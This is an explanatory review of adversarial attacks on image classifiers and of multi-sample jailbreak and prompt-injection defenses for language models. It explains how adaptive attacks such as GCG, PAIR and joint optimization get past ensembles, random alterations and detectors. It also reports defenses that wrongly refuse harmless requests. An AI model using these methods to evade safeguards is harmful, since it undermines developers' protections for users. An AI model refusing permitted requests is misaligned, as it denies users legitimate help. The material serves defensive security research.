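# What broken ensemble defenses for image classifiers teach about multi-sample defenses for language models

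## Adversarial inputs and defenses that query a model several times

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs altered to fool an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. The classifier gets the original right and the altered copy wrong, although a person can hardly tell the two apart. Researchers have proposed defenses against such inputs for more than a decade. Many of these defenses consult several models, add randomness, or transform the picture first, and other researchers have broken most of them.

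Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now face related attacks. Some of their defenses reuse methods from image classification. They make several altered copies of a prompt, run the model on each, and combine the answers. These are multi-sample defenses, meaning defenses that query one or more models several times on one request and combine the results. How much their designers can learn from the failures in image classification depends on what the two settings have in common.

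### Small changes and wrong labels

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image $x$ and searched for the change $r$ of smallest length that would make a network $f$ output some other label $l$, so that $f(x+r)=l$, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

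Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. On images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, so an attacker has to search for a direction that causes errors.

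Comparing defenses requires a numerical limit on how much an attacker may change an image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which $x'$ is adversarial if the model mislabels it and its distance from the natural input $x$ is at most some small $\epsilon$. The most common distance for images is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images store each color intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a standard bound is $\epsilon = 8/255$. An attacker may then change every value at once, each by up to eight levels in either direction, or about 3% of the range.

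Real attackers have no reason to respect this limit, and Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited". They still defend it, arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow attack will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. The limit also gives a definite meaning to robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still labels correctly under attack.

Even this narrow problem is still unsolved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles 98 defended models for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their robust accuracy averaged 53.44% at the 8/255 bound. The most robust model reached 75.28%, and it labeled 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model.

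### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find an adversarial example is to change the image to raise the loss that the network was trained to lower. The loss $L(x,y)$ is a number that is large when the network's output for image $x$ is far from the correct label $y$. Training lowers it by adjusting the network's weights, which the attacker leaves fixed. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change increases the loss.

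Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took one step in that direction, moving every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of these images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Their most famous picture, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), shows a panda that a network labels a "gibbon" after an unnoticeable change.

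Many small steps work better than one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack, begins at a random point $x_0$ within the bound and repeats the update

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $B$ is the set of images within $\epsilon$ of the original. $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves the image back into $B$ whenever a step takes it outside. With a per-pixel bound, the projection clips each pixel value. If the bound is eight levels, a value ten levels from the original is moved back to eight levels from it. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead.

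*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses typical settings, with a bound of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and 100 iterations. Four steps in one direction move a pixel value from the center of its allowed range to the limit. The other iterations let the attack reverse pixels whose best direction changes as neighboring pixels change.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will do little better than PGD. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, and the final loss values were similar. They then trained networks on the images PGD produced, a method called adversarial training, and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack they tested. The conjecture depends on gradients being informative, and a defense can make them uninformative without making the model more robust.

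### What the attacker knows

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the system's full workings, including the weights, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, but can still estimate gradients from many queries, or build the attack on another model and rely on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others. The US standards agency NIST (2025) places a range of gray-box attacks between white-box and black-box, such as those by an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

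By convention, an attacker with full knowledge of a randomized defense does not know its random choices in advance. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume the attacker knows the classifier, the defense and the distribution of its random choices, but not the choices themselves. Carlini and colleagues derive the same rule from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, under which the design is public and only a small, replaceable key stays secret. Fresh randomness at each query qualifies as a key, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

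A static attack ignores the defense, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of it. Static attacks often reuse a list of inputs that worked on an earlier model. An attacker with only black-box access can still adapt if they know, for example, that the system runs five altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defenses they examined. Nearly all of these defenses had come with adaptive evaluations, but the evaluators had typically reused an attack built for another defense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses in twelve language model defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the twelve had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most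 of them. For example, Spotlighting marks the trusted part of a prompt with special delimiters. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against prompt-based defenses like this one, while an adaptive search succeeded against Spotlighting more than 95% of the time. A low success rate for static attacks is therefore almost no evidence that a defense is secure.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

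Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to one of sixteen levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. An attacker can still reach adversarial examples by pushing enough pixels past a rounding threshold. Making gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples is called gradient masking.

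Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking built into their design. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, like the rounding above. Others were random, so the gradient from one draw was a poor guide to the next. Others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

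They also listed five symptoms, each an outcome that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative search is stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no bound on the distortion fails to reach 100% success. An attacker free to change the whole image can always fool the model, so the fault lies in the attack.
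- Random sampling within the bound, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based search found none.
- A much larger bound does not produce a much higher success rate.

Such checks remain in use. *Auto-ART*, for instance, screens models for a gap between white-box and black-box results. But this comparison is less reliable for multi-sample defenses. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomized models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks as well as gradient-based ones. If both attacks fail on a randomized defense, the gap may not appear.

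### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Two attacks dominate the literature on LLM security, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get content that the developer meant the model to refuse. Prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party, who hides instructions in data that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, to try to divert it from the user's task. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about LLM security, complained that people keep using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking.

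A jailbreak typically yields dangerous information, whereas an injection can leak a person's private data, delete files or send unauthorized emails. NIST traces many of these weaknesses to the design of LLMs, which receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text that arrives as data can act as a command.

For a multi-sample defense, the practical difference between a jailbreak and a prompt injection is how much of the input the attacker controls. A jailbreaker writes the whole request, while someone injecting a prompt usually controls one passage in a longer context, and the defender may know which passages came from outside.

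### One template for many defenses

Defenses that look unrelated turn out to have the same skeleton. The system turns an input $x$ into versions $t_1(x), \dots, t_n(x)$. Each version goes to a member $f_i$, which is one model or one run of a model, and an aggregator $A$ turns the members' outputs into a single decision:

$$F(x) = A\big(f_1(t_1(x)),\, f_2(t_2(x)),\, \dots,\, f_n(t_n(x))\big).$$

| Defense | Versions | Members | Aggregator |
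|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | The same unchanged input for all | Several different models | Mean of the scores, or majority vote |
| Input transformation | One version, for example with noise removed | One model | None needed |
| Randomized defense | One or more random alterations of the input | One model, whose internals may also be random | None for a single draw; otherwise a mean or a vote |
| Multi-sample LLM defense | Altered copies of a prompt, or the same prompt repeated | One or more language models | Majority vote, or a judge model |

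Input transformations and single-draw randomized defenses query the model only once ($n = 1$), but they are included here because multi-sample defenses use them as components. For example, SmoothLLM, an early defense against jailbreaks, combines random changes to a prompt's characters with a majority vote.

An ensemble is appealing because, if an attack fools each of five members with probability 20% and the members err independently, it fools three or more of them only about 6% of the time. But the independence assumption is weak, because the attacker knows all five members and can look for a single input $x$ on which they fail together.

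The attacker's task also depends on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs. Suppose three members assign the correct label probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, and the rest goes to one wrong label. A majority vote picks the wrong label by two to one, but averaging the probabilities favors the correct one, at about 0.62. An attacker facing a majority vote needs to push two members just past the halfway mark, while one facing the mean benefits from finding a single member that can become extremely confident in the wrong label.

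An attacker can target several parts of this template. The members may share weaknesses. The random versions follow a distribution that the attacker knows, so the attacker can optimize for average success over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. If a transformation has no usable derivative, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the transformation unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The attacker can also target the aggregator itself.

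### Where images and text part ways

The formula does not require $x$ to be an image. The attacks on it are less general, and four differences between image classifiers and language models determine how well they transfer.

Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. Text is discrete because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". A gradient attack on text has to compute a direction in the model's internal number space and then jump to a real token. Nasr and colleagues also observe that small changes in wording can shift a model's behavior in large, unpredictable ways. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a 20-token suffix, while a typical run of PGD on an image takes 100 gradient steps. A failed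 gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that an LLM defense works, because gradients are poor guides even without the defense.

Text also has no agreed bound on what counts as a small change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the bound for images made sense as a proxy for requiring the picture to keep its true label, since replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. Jailbreaks have no such requirement. The developer wants no prompt to produce harmful output, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. The lack of an agreed bound matters most for certificates, because a certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the decision.

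The third difference is that an image classifier returns a label, which anyone can check, while a language model returns free text. Deciding whether that text is harmful takes judgment, which researchers usually delegate to another language model. In *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies with its own experiments, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) rejudged identical outputs and found that the measured success rate changed with the description of the harmful behavior given to the judge. They also found that a low success rate can mean that the model was unable to carry out a disguised request, not that it was safe. Prompt injections are easier to score because researchers can check, for example, whether an email was sent. Free text also complicates voting within a defense. An aggregator can count labels directly, but it must first reduce each paragraph of text to something countable, such as "refused"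 or "complied", and an attack can also fool a judge model that does this.

Finally, an attacker can persuade a language model with role-play, invented pretexts or gradual escalation over several turns. These attacks work through meaning, as does splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. On images, simple algorithms outperform any human attacker, but Rando and colleagues judged that people still outperformed automated methods on language models. The gap may have narrowed since, given the success rates that Nasr and colleagues reached with automated search, though the human attackers in their study, drawn from a competition with over 500 participants, succeeded in every scenario they faced. For multi-sample defenses, the kind of attack probably matters more than whether a person or an algorithm wrote it. An optimized suffix often looks like gibberish and may depend on its exact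 characters, much as an image perturbation depends on its exact pixels. A persuasive story remains persuasive with a few letters changed, so there is less reason to expect random alterations to stop it.

Rando and colleagues report the view that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier must apply every label in the right context while a language model need only avoid certain content. They reply that the same knowledge can take countless forms, including a series of harmless questions. The view is still partly right about the aggregator, because a chatbot can refuse whenever its members disagree, while a classifier that must name a label cannot. However, unnecessary refusals turn away users with legitimate requests.

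## How multi-sample LLM defenses work

The designer of a multi-sample defense decides how the versions of a request will differ, how many to run, and what to return after the model has replied to them. SmoothLLM, from October 2023, is about the simplest such design, and the others are easiest to understand by how they differ from it.

### SmoothLLM

The idea came from the fragility of optimized suffixes. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, used GCG to produce suffixes for Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models of that year. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When they changed 10% of each suffix's characters at random, success fell below 1% for some kinds of change. A defender does not know where the suffix is, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. It has five steps:

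1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and alter a share $q$ of the characters in each. A "swap" replaces scattered characters with random ones, an "insert" adds a random character after each chosen position, and a "patch" overwrites one unbroken stretch.
2. Run the model on every copy to get replies $R_1, \dots, R_N$.
3. Judge each reply, with $J(R_j) = 1$ if it is jailbroken and 0 if not.
4. Set the verdict $V = 1$ if $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j J(R_j) > \gamma$, and $V = 0$ otherwise. The usual threshold is $\gamma = 1/2$.
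5. Pick at random one reply whose own judgment equals $V$, and return it.

In the GCG experiments, the judge was a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any reply without one counted as jailbroken. The vote is therefore between answering and refusing. Normal answers to a harmless question also count as jailbroken, but this does no damage, because the majority favors answering and the user gets a reply. If most copies of a harmful prompt get through, step 5 returns one of the harmful replies.

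The Llama 2 jailbreak prompts average 168 characters, 95 of them in an optimized suffix. With five copies and 10% of characters swapped, each copy of a prompt that long has 16 new characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If the model complies with the third copy and refuses the other four, the judgments are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, their mean is 0.2, and the user receives one of the four refusals. A harmless prompt like "What time does the museum open?" has three characters changed, so one copy might read "Whkt time does t#e museum opeg?", which a model can probably still answer.

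Once the prompt is fixed, the copies are independent draws, so the binomial arithmetic is sound here, though it was doubtful for an ensemble of different models. If each copy defeats the attack with probability 0.8, a majority vote of five stops it 94% of the time, and a vote of 25 nearly always does. However, the attacker writes the prompt and so influences that probability. At 0.4, five copies stop the attack only 32% of the time, and 25 copies only 15%. Adding copies makes the vote more likely to give the result a single copy usually gives, whether or not that result stops the attack.

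The original SmoothLLM results are dated, since they cover models from 2023 and mostly static attacks. With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both open models. With only two copies and 10% swaps, it fell from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. An adaptive version of GCG did no better than the static one in the same study. SmoothLLM was less consistent against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes and revises readable jailbreaks. It cut PAIR's success by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Those are the best results from a sweep over $N$ and $q$, and a defender facing an unknown attack would not know which settings work best.

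With four copies or fewer, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than changing a smaller share. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the judge counted this as a jailbreak because it contained no refusal phrase.

SmoothLLM also makes replies worse for ordinary users, because the model answers a damaged copy of their question. Robey and colleagues tried a variant that returns the reply to the unaltered prompt if at least one copy does not jailbreak the model. This variant did not reduce performance on harmless prompts from an instruction-following benchmark. Taken literally, however, the rule also gives the attacker the reply to the original attack when the model refuses every copy, so the published description presumably leaves out a check.

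### Dropping parts of the prompt

RA-LLM, which predates SmoothLLM by a month, has such a check (Cao, Cao et al., 2023, *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*). The model first replies to the full prompt. If that reply opens with a stock refusal, the system refuses. Otherwise, it makes 20 copies of the prompt, each missing a random 30% of the tokens, and generates only about the first ten tokens of each reply, which is enough to spot a refusal. If more than 20% of the copies (at least five) draw a refusal, the system refuses. If not, the user gets the reply to the full prompt.

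The low threshold matters more than the switch from altering characters to dropping tokens. The earlier attack that each copy stops with probability 0.4 beats a majority vote of five about two times in three, but it would trip RA-LLM's threshold about 95% of the time. The low threshold also risks refusing harmless requests. In an example from Cao and colleagues, "Do you like apples?" can turn into "Do you apples?" and draw a puzzled reply that looks like a refusal. If one copy in ten of a harmless prompt drew such a reply, the system would wrongly refuse about 4% of the time.

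In their 2023 experiments, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 98.7% to 10.7%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 99.3% to 98.7%. On Guanaco, another open model, GCG's success rate fell from 96.0% to 6.7%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 95.3% to 92.0%. They also tested five popular handwritten role-play jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, where the success rate fell from 82.0% to 8.0%. This is some evidence that random alterations can stop more than gibberish. A role-play prompt that still works with a few misspellings may fail when it loses 30% of its words. But these were fixed prompts from a public website, and nobody had rewritten them to work with words missing.

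### Rewriting the prompt

Another way to spare harmless prompts is to change their wording but keep their meaning. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents SemanticSmooth, in which the model itself rewrites each copy. The system uses seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing, and converting the text to markdown, a simple formatting language. The rest follows SmoothLLM, with a judge, a majority vote and one reply that agrees with the majority.

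Different rewrites suit different prompts. Spelling correction removes much of a gibberish suffix but doesn't change a well-written story. A summary may drop the fictional frame that made the story work as an attack, but it can also drop details that a harmless user needs. SemanticSmooth therefore includes a small network that takes the prompt and assigns a probability to each rewrite. In training, the network gets a reward of 1 when the model refuses an attack or answers a harmless prompt correctly, and −1 otherwise. The trained network mostly selected summaries and markdown for attacks, and spelling or tense changes for harmless prompts.

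The results below are for Vicuna, with attacks prepared against the undefended model. AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and erase-and-check looks for harmful text in shortened versions of a prompt. The last column gives the share of instructions the model followed in harmless prompts.

| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Instructions followed |
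|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% |
| SemanticSmooth, summaries only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| SemanticSmooth, rewrites chosen at random | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the learned choice, since choosing randomly among the same rewrites does little better against PAIR than swapping characters. To that extent, the network works as a jailbreak detector, and an attack it can't distinguish from a harmless prompt would get the gentlest rewrites. Its training data included GCG and PAIR prompts but no AutoDAN prompts. It also included harmless prompts from the same benchmark used for the last column. Each attack figure is based on 50 harmful requests, so one more success adds two percentage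 points. Quality also fell more on Llama 2, where the share of instructions followed dropped from 44.7% to 31.1%.

When Ji and colleagues ran the attacks directly against the defended Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time, down from 76% without a defense, and AutoDAN succeeded 42% of the time, down from 90%. Despite this reduction, an attacker who can try several requests still has a good chance of success.

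In the same study, Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, and the gibberish suffix disappeared in only 17. In the others it became a readable instruction, such as one to write the answer as a poem or as computer code. Human evaluators who saw one reply and two paraphrased prompts picked the matching prompt 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. So at least some of the apparent noise carries meaning for the model. Paraphrasing then stops the attack less by deleting the suffix than by restating it in a form the model is more likely to refuse.

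### Disagreement as an alarm

SmoothLLM, RA-LLM and SemanticSmooth all depend on telling refusals from answers. That distinction helps little against prompt injection, where a successful attack often produces an ordinary-looking reply. For example, an instruction injected into a scam email may make an LLM spam filter output "Not spam".

In *JailGuard*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measure how much the replies differ instead of checking for refusals. They reason that attacks are fragile, so small changes to the input will make an attack work on some variants and fail on others, while replies to a harmless input will stay much the same. JailGuard makes eight variants of the input, using methods that range from random deletions to translating the text into another language and back. It converts each reply into a vector that represents its meaning, computes the similarity of every pair,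 and rescales each reply's similarities to all the replies so that they sum to 1. It then compares these distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. If the divergence between any two distributions exceeds a threshold, 0.02 for text on GPT-3.5, JailGuard raises an alarm.

Suppose there are three variants, two replies are identical, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The rescaled rows are (0.45, 0.45, 0.09) for the matching replies and (0.14, 0.14, 0.71) for the odd one out. The largest divergence is about 1.1, far over the threshold. If the similarity were 0.9, the largest divergence would be about 0.005 and the input would pass. When the model refuses every variant, the replies agree perfectly, so JailGuard has a separate rule that treats unanimous refusal as an attack.

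Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 11,000 inputs covering 15 types of jailbreak and injection, some of them in images. It classified 86.14% of text inputs correctly, and using four variants instead of eight did not reduce accuracy much. Accuracy on harmless inputs was above 80%, so nearly a fifth of them could still trigger false alarms. Zhang and colleagues warn that they tuned the settings on these attack types and that the system may perform worse on others. A more basic weakness is that an attack that works on every variant produces no disagreement, so the system raises no alarm.

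Agreement between runs can also signal an attack. MELON, a defense for agents, repeats a run with the user's task masked and treats matching tool calls in both runs as a sign of injection.

### Repeated sampling against prompt injection

Language models choose words partly at random, so a defender can also get different replies by running the same prompt several times. A technique called self-consistency takes the most frequent answer. The 2026 paper *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* surveys defenses, including a safety version in which the model judges each of its replies as safe or harmful, and the system follows the majority and refuses if there is a tie. This needs no second model, but it fails when the attack makes every reply unsafe.

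*SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this failure is common with prompt injection. Self-consistency works for arithmetic because a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while its correct answers agree. An injected instruction pushes all the samples toward the same wrong answer. In the paper's experiments, the attacker's answer often won the majority vote.

SecInfer changes both the sampling and the vote. It generates five replies, each under a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) drawn at random from a set that encourages different styles of step-by-step reasoning. The aggregator then uses the user's task, which the defender knows and the attacker cannot change. If the task has a fixed list of possible answers, the aggregator discards every reply outside that list and takes the most frequent of the rest. Suppose a model has to sort news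 articles by topic, and an injection tells it to do spam detection instead. If four replies are "spam" and one is "Sports", the aggregator chooses "Sports" because it is the only valid topic.

Open-ended tasks such as summarizing have no list to check replies against. SecInfer groups the replies by meaning and takes the most central reply from each group. A judge model receives these replies and the user's instruction, then picks the reply that best carries out the instruction or rejects them all. The judge also receives the reasoning that led to each reply, which may show where the model began to follow the injected text.

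Liu and colleagues tested SecInfer on four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, against seven existing attacks. Attack success fell to nearly zero, and performance without an attack stayed about the same. They also report that SecInfer works for agents on the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks, and that it withstood six adaptive attacks, some aimed at the judge. But they designed the adaptive attacks themselves, and such tests have often proved too weak. The filter also removes nothing if the injected task has the same list of answers as the user's, as they acknowledge. In that case, an attacker who wants the sports article filed under "Business" faces only an ordinary majority vote.

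Letting a model reason longer before answering also uses extra computation and can make prompt injection harder, but it produces a single answer, so there is nothing to combine.

### Votes among guard models

A guard model is a classifier that reads a prompt or a reply and estimates whether it is part of an attack. Several guards can vote on the same unaltered text, so a guard ensemble is the multi-sample defense most similar to the ensembles used for images.

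*GuardNet* (2026) combines three small networks that detect jailbreaks and injections. One has a low rate of false alarms, another catches nearly all attacks but raises more false alarms, and the third sorts prompts into 15 classes, one of them harmless. The system averages their probabilities and reached an F1 score of 0.92, higher than any of the three alone. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect. Because the networks only classify, they are less exposed than a chatbot to instructions hidden in the text. But as in any ensemble that averages, an attacker who thoroughly fools one network may not need to fool the others.

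Guards can also act in sequence. In *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a safety classifier screens the input, and several judge models vote after the main model replies. The full system scored an average F1 of 0.91. The classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it ranked a random attack above a random harmless input 94% of the time. F1 and AUROC are on different scales, so we can't tell from these figures how much the vote added. F1 scores on a fixed test set also don't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the guards.

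### Delay, computation and lost quality

Processing $N$ copies requires about $N$ times the computation, but it doesn't always take $N$ times as long, because a server can process copies in parallel. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM took 3.7 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. SemanticSmooth rewrites each copy before the model replies to it, so it needs roughly two model runs per copy, plus the judge.

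| Defense | Model runs per request | Measured time | Effect on harmless requests | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | $N$ replies, typically up to 20 | 4.2 s in total with 10 copies | Accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 77.4% to 71.9% (20 copies, $q$ = 5%) | Robey and colleagues |
| RA-LLM | One full reply and up to 20 short ones | 3.9 s on top of 21 s | Requests answered fell from 99.3% to 98.7% | Cao and colleagues |
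| SecInfer | Five replies, and a judge for open-ended tasks | About 0.6 s per sample | About the same as undefended | Liu and colleagues |

The times come from different hardware and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. Cao and colleagues timed RA-LLM on attack prompts, and the system stops early once enough copies have drawn a refusal. A harmless request normally has to go through all 20 copies, so RA-LLM's figure understates the time such a request takes.

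Repeated generation looks slow in some newer comparisons. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that a defense that generates and ranks five candidate replies added about 7.5 seconds on an open 8-billion-parameter model. Adding one example of safe behavior to the prompt took 0.05 seconds.

Hong and colleagues ran the broadest test of quality and protection together, using SmoothLLM and JailGuard on eleven models, including GPT-5.2. They attacked the defended system as a whole, and most of the attacks disguised the request or wrapped it in a story instead of adding gibberish. On the six models available only as hosted services, SmoothLLM lowered the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 22.8%, and JailGuard lowered it from 26.6% to 16.5%. The reductions were larger on the five open models, from 37.9% to 30.5% with SmoothLLM and to 17.5% with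 JailGuard. SmoothLLM took 104 seconds per run and JailGuard took 80, while a simple input filter took under six.

SmoothLLM sometimes led a model to give a harmful reply to a prompt it had answered safely without the defense. On the hosted models this happened with 6.7% of attacked prompts, and on the open models it happened even with 11.3% of harmful requests that contained no attack. One likely reason is that random changes can garble the words that would have prompted a refusal.

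How much a defense lowers response quality depends on the test. On the open models, SmoothLLM barely changed multiple-choice accuracy, which rose 1.4 points, but it lowered scores on two tests of following detailed written instructions by 13 and 14 points. A model can often pick the right option from a misspelled question and still miss a requirement about format or length. JailGuard's failures were mostly refusals. It raised the refusal rate on harmless open-ended requests by 26 points for the hosted models and 34 for the open ones. We would expect this from a detector that treats varied replies as suspicious, since an open-ended question has many good answers.

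Combining different kinds of defense can also make a model less helpful. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) found that most combinations improved safety, but those that made the model more cautious in general reduced helpfulness more than those that helped it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

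## Why one input can fool every member of an ensemble

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining weak defenses for image classifiers produces a strong one, since an attacker who can beat each defense might still fail to beat them all at once. The researchers attacked two defenses whose designers had chosen parts to complement one another, and a third they assembled from three unrelated detectors. All three combinations failed, and the attacker needed little extra distortion to beat them.

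### Three combinations of weak defenses

PGD stays inside a fixed bound. He and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that works, by minimizing

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,J(F(x'),y^*).$$

The first term is the squared length of the change, and $J$ is a penalty that falls as the classifier $F$ moves toward the wrong label $y^*$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them. The average length of the successful changes indicates how well a defense works. Handwritten digits need longer changes than the photographs in CIFAR-10, so results on one are a poor guide to results on the other.

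The first target was feature squeezing, which classifies an image three times: as it is, with fewer color levels, and after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. Reducing the color levels should erase small changes to many pixels, and the filter should erase large changes to a few. If any two of the three lists of class probabilities differ too much, the system rejects the image. Against static attacks, it had been right 99.74% of the time on a test set that was half adversarial.

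An adaptive attacker needs an image to which all three branches give the same wrong label. He et al. ran their optimizer on the plain and smoothed branches together. Color reduction has no useful gradient, so they used that branch only when checking whether a candidate image passed the detector. The attack succeeded on every image. On digits, the average change had a length of 4.76, compared with 3.86 against color reduction alone and 1.38 with no defense.

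On CIFAR-10, the combination looked weaker than color reduction alone, since the attack fooled it with changes of length 0.60 rather than 0.95. That can hardly be true, because an image that gets past all three branches will nearly always get past color reduction alone. The search against color reduction must have missed some smaller changes, so these lengths are upper limits on what an attacker needs. The adversarial photographs were also less suspicious than the untouched originals by the detector's measure, with an average disagreement score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

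The second target, specialists+1, is closer to an ordinary ensemble. It has one generalist network that recognizes all ten digits and twenty specialists that each recognize only some of them. Each digit has two specialists, one covering the digits that attacks most often confuse with it and one covering the rest. When the generalist and every specialist that covers a digit agree on that digit, the prediction gets high confidence. Otherwise the system takes a majority vote, and low agreement marks the image as suspicious. The designers assumed that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists together.

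The attack on it adds up the members' penalties:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{j:\,y^*\in U_j} J(F_j(x'),y^*),$$

where $U_j$ is the set of labels that member $j$ can give. This is still one optimization over one image. It produced a unanimous wrong answer for every digit, so the system had the highest possible confidence in each mistake. The average change was 2.50, or 81% more than for a single classifier.

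For the third target, He and colleagues combined three published detectors of adversarial images. Gong and colleagues' detector examines the image, Metzen and colleagues' examines the classifier's inner layers, and Feinman and colleagues' checks whether the activity in the last hidden layer looks typical. The system raises an alarm if any detector does. Each detector gives a score $D_j(x)$ that is positive for an alarm, so the attacker can avoid all three by keeping the largest score, $\max_j D_j(x)$, below zero. He and colleagues added "adversarial" to the classifier as an extra class and ran their usual attack toward any other class. The necessary change grew by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.18 is less than one of the 256 color levels per value.

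They then built attacks against one detector at a time and counted how often these also fooled the others:

| Attack built against | Fools Gong's detector | Fools Metzen's detector | Fools Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

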